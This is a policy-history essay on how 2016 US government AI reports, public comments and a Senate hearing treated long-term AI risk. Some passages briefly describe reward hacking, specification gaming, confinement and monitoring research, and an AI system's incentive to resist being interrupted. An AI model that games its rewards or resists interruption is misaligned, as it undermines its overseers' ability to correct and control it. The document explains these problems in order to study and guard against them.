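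Officials wanted AI to become a mature branch of engineering, like the design of aircraft or bridges, that relied on established theory and trained professionals instead of intuition. In recommendation 19 they asked AI researchers, safety experts and their professional societies to work together towards this, but they gave no agency the job and set no deadline.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also included advice from Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Moore said that because AI systems were so opaque, the most effective protection was to make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each one. This works for failures that people can think of, but a system much more intelligent than its testers might cause others.

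The same chapter contains a surprisingly strict rule that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if its developers cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. The OSTP report left developers to decide whether a system was fit for release, whereas the MONITOR Act would give the government the final decision on advanced models.

### What the R&D plan added

The committee had said that the government should invest in research on longer-term risks. The National Science and Technology Council's R&D plan was the document for specifying what kind of research, and three of its seven strategies are relevant.

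Strategy 1, on long-term research, includes work on general AI that could learn, reason, plan and create across many subjects, and carry knowledge from one to another. The task force thought this would take a sustained effort because existing systems needed a lot of re-engineering before they could do anything new. It did not discuss the dangers of achieving general AI in that passage.

Strategy 3 deals with ethics. The task force acknowledged that ethical principles are usually vague, differ between cultures and are hard to turn into code. In one of the designs it described, a second program checks the first program's actions against law and ethics. Another relies on safety engineering to prevent harm, and a third uses formal logic to rule out forbidden actions. The task force also suggested training systems on difficult moral cases labeled with the preferred answer.

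Strategy 4 covers safety. One of the problems it lists is "goal misspecification", when the goals people program into a system differ from the ones they meant. This was the danger that Dafoe and Russell would stress within weeks in their reply to Etzioni. Strategy 4 ends with a passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which says that AI may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", or making substantial changes to its own software. The task force called for four kinds of research:

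- systems that monitor themselves to check that they still behave as their designers originally intended
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system works out what its users want
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

The plan went further than the OSTP report on the technical side. The OSTP report treated self-improving AI as a speculative idea that should barely affect policy, while the plan treated it as a research problem, named some places to start, and cited a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. But this passage is two sentences long and has no budget. The two documents are consistent, and both give very little support to the half of the committee's argument about preparing for the long term.

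The Trump administration kept the passage word for word in the 2019 update from the National Science and Technology Council. The update's new material on safety mostly concerned attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data, although it also called for containment methods that would keep pace with AI's capabilities. A list of agency work since 2016 includes three research programmes to protect AI from attack, guidance on automated vehicles and a military commitment to AI safety, but no programme on value learning or self-modifying systems. Agencies may have funded such work without it appearing on the list.

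The Biden administration dropped the passage in 2023 and wrote instead that long-term risks remained, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". Officials also listed as a long-term risk "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the job, like the robot that switches off its vision. In 2016 officials had presented this as a practical problem with housecleaning. The new text is more open about what could go wrong but less useful to a researcher, because officials removed the four lines of work and wrote only that the risks "need additional research".

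In July 2025, the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a new R&D plan that would prioritize understanding how AI systems work, controlling them and making them robust.

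## How the reports were cited in the policy debate of late 2016

The public comments that officials posted on 6 September included both sides of the argument about long-term risk. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had limited each comment to 2,000 words.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to control AI more capable than people, collected responses about safety in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Some respondents wanted the government to fund work on long-term risk, while others mainly wanted it to avoid alarming people. Because MIRI chose responses that discussed safety, the collection doesn't show how many of the 161 respondents cared about long-term risk.

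### The case for early research

Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, listed four topics that researchers could start on immediately: scalable oversight, reward hacking, value learning and interruptibility. His example of reward hacking was a system that causes problems to earn a reward for solving them. An interruption could reduce a system's future reward, which gives it an incentive to resist being interrupted, and work on interruptibility would remove that incentive.

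Andrew Critch of MIRI was more worried about researchers' habits. Machine learning had advanced quickly through trial and error, which Critch thought useful for the time being but unsuitable for a machine that might find clever ways around its constraints. He wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, asked for public money so that researchers could work on aligning AI with its users' values before something went wrong.

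All three made an argument about lead time, as Dafoe and Russell would in their reply to Etzioni that autumn. None of the three arguments depended on general AI being close.

Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He thought software copies of human brains might do even more harm, because the richest and most powerful people could use them to be in many places at once.

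### The case against alarm

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce responded to fears of this kind by saying that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". He thought people who worried about rogue AI were assuming that machines could become sentient. This is a poor answer to Bostrom, whose list doesn't depend on sentience. A system that causes problems so it can solve them is still pursuing the goal people gave it.

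Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made the better argument that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not talk as though it were known to exist. He argued that alarm might distract them from benefits such as better medical diagnosis. Hagemann also thought private organisations were ahead of government in thinking about general AI, citing OpenAI. But Goodfellow, of OpenAI, had just told the government that public funding would help.

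Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. He also thought that people who overrate AI may use it carelessly, and that when it disappoints them, the backlash can reduce funding and slow research.

In AAAI's submission, Stephen Smith wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of a threat should not curtail research. But he also called research on safer AI urgent and asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He proposed a form of regulation too, suggesting that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

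AAAI and MIRI agreed that safety research needed money but disagreed about what kind of problem safety was. Smith held that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so researchers could borrow from existing safety engineering. If so, the methods used for aircraft and power stations would solve much of the problem. Critch thought a sufficiently capable system would behave more like an intelligent opponent, in which case those methods would fail on the most capable systems, where failure would matter most.

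Alex Kozak of X, Google's former research lab, avoided the question. Kozak endorsed work on the cleaning-robot problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" because solving them would lead to better products.

### How both camps could claim the OSTP report

MIRI called the OSTP report "very promising". It was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It also noted that the report cited a MIRI paper on past predictions about AI. MIRI reproduced the whole passage, including the less welcome sentence that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

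That sentence suited Day and Hagemann, and press coverage told readers not to worry about killer robots. Both readings were fair, since the text contained both a promise of research and a dismissal. But the promised research depended on later budgets, while the dismissal applied immediately. MIRI was a small organisation whose concerns had rarely appeared in a White House document, so its optimism was reasonable, but it concerned what the government might do next.

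Officials and respondents were drawing on the same ideas that summer, so the overlap between the submissions and the October documents does not show that the submissions shaped the documents. Two of Bostrom's topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking, appear in the OSTP report, and value learning appears in the R&D plan, but officials took the first two from "Concrete Problems". Hagemann and the officials both called the risk speculative, but that was a common view among AI researchers, so officials need not have taken it from Hagemann.

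### The Senate takes up AI

The Senate hearing on 30 November 2016, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", is better evidence of how people used the documents, because the witnesses' written statements have footnotes. The Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness held it three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The subcommittee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called it the first congressional hearing on AI.

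The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) described the OSTP report's 23 recommendations and its companion research plan before listing the witnesses. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) accordingly presented the hearing as a follow-up to the White House's work. The announcement shows that the committee knew of the report and thought it useful background, but senators might have taken up AI without it, and Cruz's remarks suggest that they had another reason to be interested.

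Cruz's opening statement, published as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention the White House or Stanford. He quoted the consultancy Accenture's prediction that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, and also quoted the research firm Forrester on rising investment and the *Wall Street Journal* on Chinese companies' ambitions. He warned that giving up leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could affect national security.

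Four witnesses testified. Three submitted statements directly relevant to how the reports were received: Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*; Moore (2016), in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*; and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*. The fourth was Steve Chien, who worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

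| Text | Which of the three documents it cites | For what | On long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce Committee announcement | OSTP report and R&D plan | Background to the hearing | Nothing |
| Cruz's opening statement | None | – | A passing mention of "potential threats" |
| Horvitz | None | – | One sentence on fears that systems might modify themselves |
| Brockman | OSTP report and R&D plan | Research spending, monitoring of progress, meetings with industry, a diverse workforce | A call to consider safety early, with no mention of losing control |
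| Moore | OSTP report and R&D plan | Research on safety and trust, and on how people and machines work together | Nothing on superintelligence |

Nobody in the table cited the Stanford report, not even Horvitz, who had founded and endowed the study behind it. He was testifying for Microsoft, and a survey of life in a North American city in 2030 may have seemed less useful to senators than the hospital and road-safety statistics that fill much of his statement.

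Horvitz did refer to talks he had given at two of the OSTP workshops, in Washington and Pittsburgh. This is firm evidence that a member of the committee overseeing the Stanford study was speaking at White House events, one of them on safety and control, while the panel was still finishing its report. The October documents leave this unclear. It makes Grosz and Stone's claim to have influenced the workshops somewhat more plausible, provided they meant the influence of the people involved and not of the report.

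### What the witnesses wanted from the documents

Moore used the October documents mainly to support his call for research. He called them an "excellent starting point" for identifying what the government should fund, and agreed that AI needed a science of safety, dependability and trust. Engineers traditionally check a system against a specification, but that works less well when the system keeps learning after the check. Moore wanted new methods and places to test them. He also thought deep learning could take the field beyond narrow AI to systems that handle many complex tasks. He presented this as an opportunity and raised no question about control.

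Brockman made the most specific use of the OSTP report. He endorsed its call to watch AI's progress and its request that the subcommittee on machine learning meet companies regularly. He said OpenAI and its peers could use those meetings to learn what the government needed them to monitor. Officials had hoped for this sort of voluntary cooperation in recommendation 12. Brockman also wanted the government to invest in forecasting and run competitions that measured progress in the real world.

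His reason was that AI was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", and the general systems would need new tests. By "general" he meant systems with many abilities that could improvise when they got stuck, which was an easier standard to meet than the OSTP report's. His description fits the language models that OpenAI later built well.

Brockman showed less foresight about openness. He told senators that industry labs were "publishing everything they discover", apart from the details of their products, because publication attracted the best scientists. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained, citing competition as well as safety. The officials who warned in October 2016 that competition might make labs more secretive understood the incentives better than Brockman did.

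Brockman combined the R&D plan's figure of $1.1 billion in federal AI spending with evidence, cited by Jason Furman, that society would benefit from two to four times as much basic research as it was funding. That estimate covered basic research in general, so it doesn't show how much more AI research was needed. Engadget reported that Brockman also told the hearing that the technology industry had spent $8 billion over the previous year.

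The witnesses gave some reasons for taxpayers to fund more research even though companies were already spending so much. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reports Chien's point that companies have no clear financial motive to explore the solar system. It also reports Moore's point that colleagues building better prosthetic hands were struggling for funds while industry was offering academics packages worth millions of dollars. These are good examples of research that a market may neglect. Still, universities, NASA and AI companies all stood to gain from federal research, so the witnesses' agreement on funding is weaker evidence than it sounds.

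The research community's account had the same emphasis. The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents university departments and industrial labs, and Moore sat on its government affairs committee. CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) presents federal investment in basic research as the main recommendation from the hearing. Computing researchers largely took the White House's work that autumn as a case for funding, which the R&D plan had made in detail.

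The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sent the committee a statement urging "algorithmic transparency" so that people could hold those who use automated systems to account. EPIC's *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions both White House documents as background to the hearing, but EPIC was campaigning for transparency through several lawsuits of its own, and there is no sign that it got the idea from those documents.

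### The question about Skynet

Cruz raised long-term risk by asking how worried people should be about AI. Referring to the *Terminator* films, he added, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" He also asked about Elon Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon". Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, Brockman's employer.

According to CRA, the witnesses agreed that AI posed no imminent threat given the state of the technology. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could do only very specific things. This is close to the Stanford panel's verdict, but the witnesses had every reason to reach it independently, and none of them cited the report. They also agreed that it was time to start thinking about the danger, a point the Stanford panel had left out of its verdict. Horvitz said it was useful to imagine the worst outcomes in order to prevent them. According to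 Route Fifty (2016), he considered Skynet's abilities nowhere near possible, but thought researchers should already be asking how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

The Register reports that Brockman put general AI "ten to a hundred years away". The early end of that range was 2026, while Holdren and Smith had called human-level machines "very unlikely" by 2036. A range that wide is hardly a forecast, but it didn't support the confidence in their letter. Brockman still thought it more important to work on questions people could answer at the time, because this would help with later ones. The White House made a similar argument about policy. Brockman had certainly read the OSTP report, but he could easily have reached this view himself.

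The exchange seems to have been a small part of the hearing. CRA gives it one paragraph, and Engadget mentions only Cruz's "limp Skynet joke" before moving on to hackers. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* leaves it out and leads with the possibility of the United States losing its advantage.

Senators were much more interested in competition and skills. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how the country could win the "talent war", and Moore said it should begin by encouraging middle-school children to learn mathematics and science. Gary Peters, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, talked about the roughly 35,000 people killed each year on American roads, mostly through human error. The hearing also covered bias in data, cybersecurity, and who should pay when an intelligent machine makes a mistake. Horvitz devoted a long passage of his statement to jobs, calling for urgent retraining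 and warning that the gap between people with and without technical skills could widen.

### The jobs report and the change of president

In October the NSTC promised a further report on automation and the economy, and recommendation 15 asked for it by the end of the year. The Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December, citing the October recommendation as the report's origin. The October report's influence is clear because the same administration made the recommendation and carried it out.

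*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the White House report of December 2016, cited estimates that automation threatened between 9% and 47% of jobs over the next decade or two, but did not try to settle on a figure. Much of that gap comes from whether researchers count whole occupations or the separate tasks within each job, some of which are hard to automate. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. It also found that low-paid work was the most exposed, with 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour likely to come under pressure.

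The administration proposed investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and helping those who lost their jobs, including through stronger unemployment insurance. Many of these measures needed money from Congress or years of work by federal agencies, and the administration had one month left in office.

The election affected the October recommendations in the same way. They were mostly requests to federal agencies and were not required by law, so the next president could drop them without Congress. When Brockman urged senators to support OSTP's plan for monitoring AI, the officials who had written it were about to leave office. Technology companies were already turning to the incoming administration. The Hill reports that on the day of the hearing, a coalition of trade associations whose members included Google and Facebook sent Trump a friendly letter.

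The new administration soon made its attitude to the December report clear. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, told Axios that AI replacing American workers was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar. Public consultation also suffered. EPIC (2018) described a petition in which scientific organisations, including the ACM, and nearly 100 experts asked OSTP to invite public comments on AI policy, as it had done without a petition in 2016.

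Other parts of the work survived. At a 2019 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a speaker noted that the White House had issued an executive order on American leadership in AI and updated the 2016 R&D plan. The plan was probably easier for a new president to keep because it listed research that both parties could support and fit the concern about China that Cruz had expressed in November.
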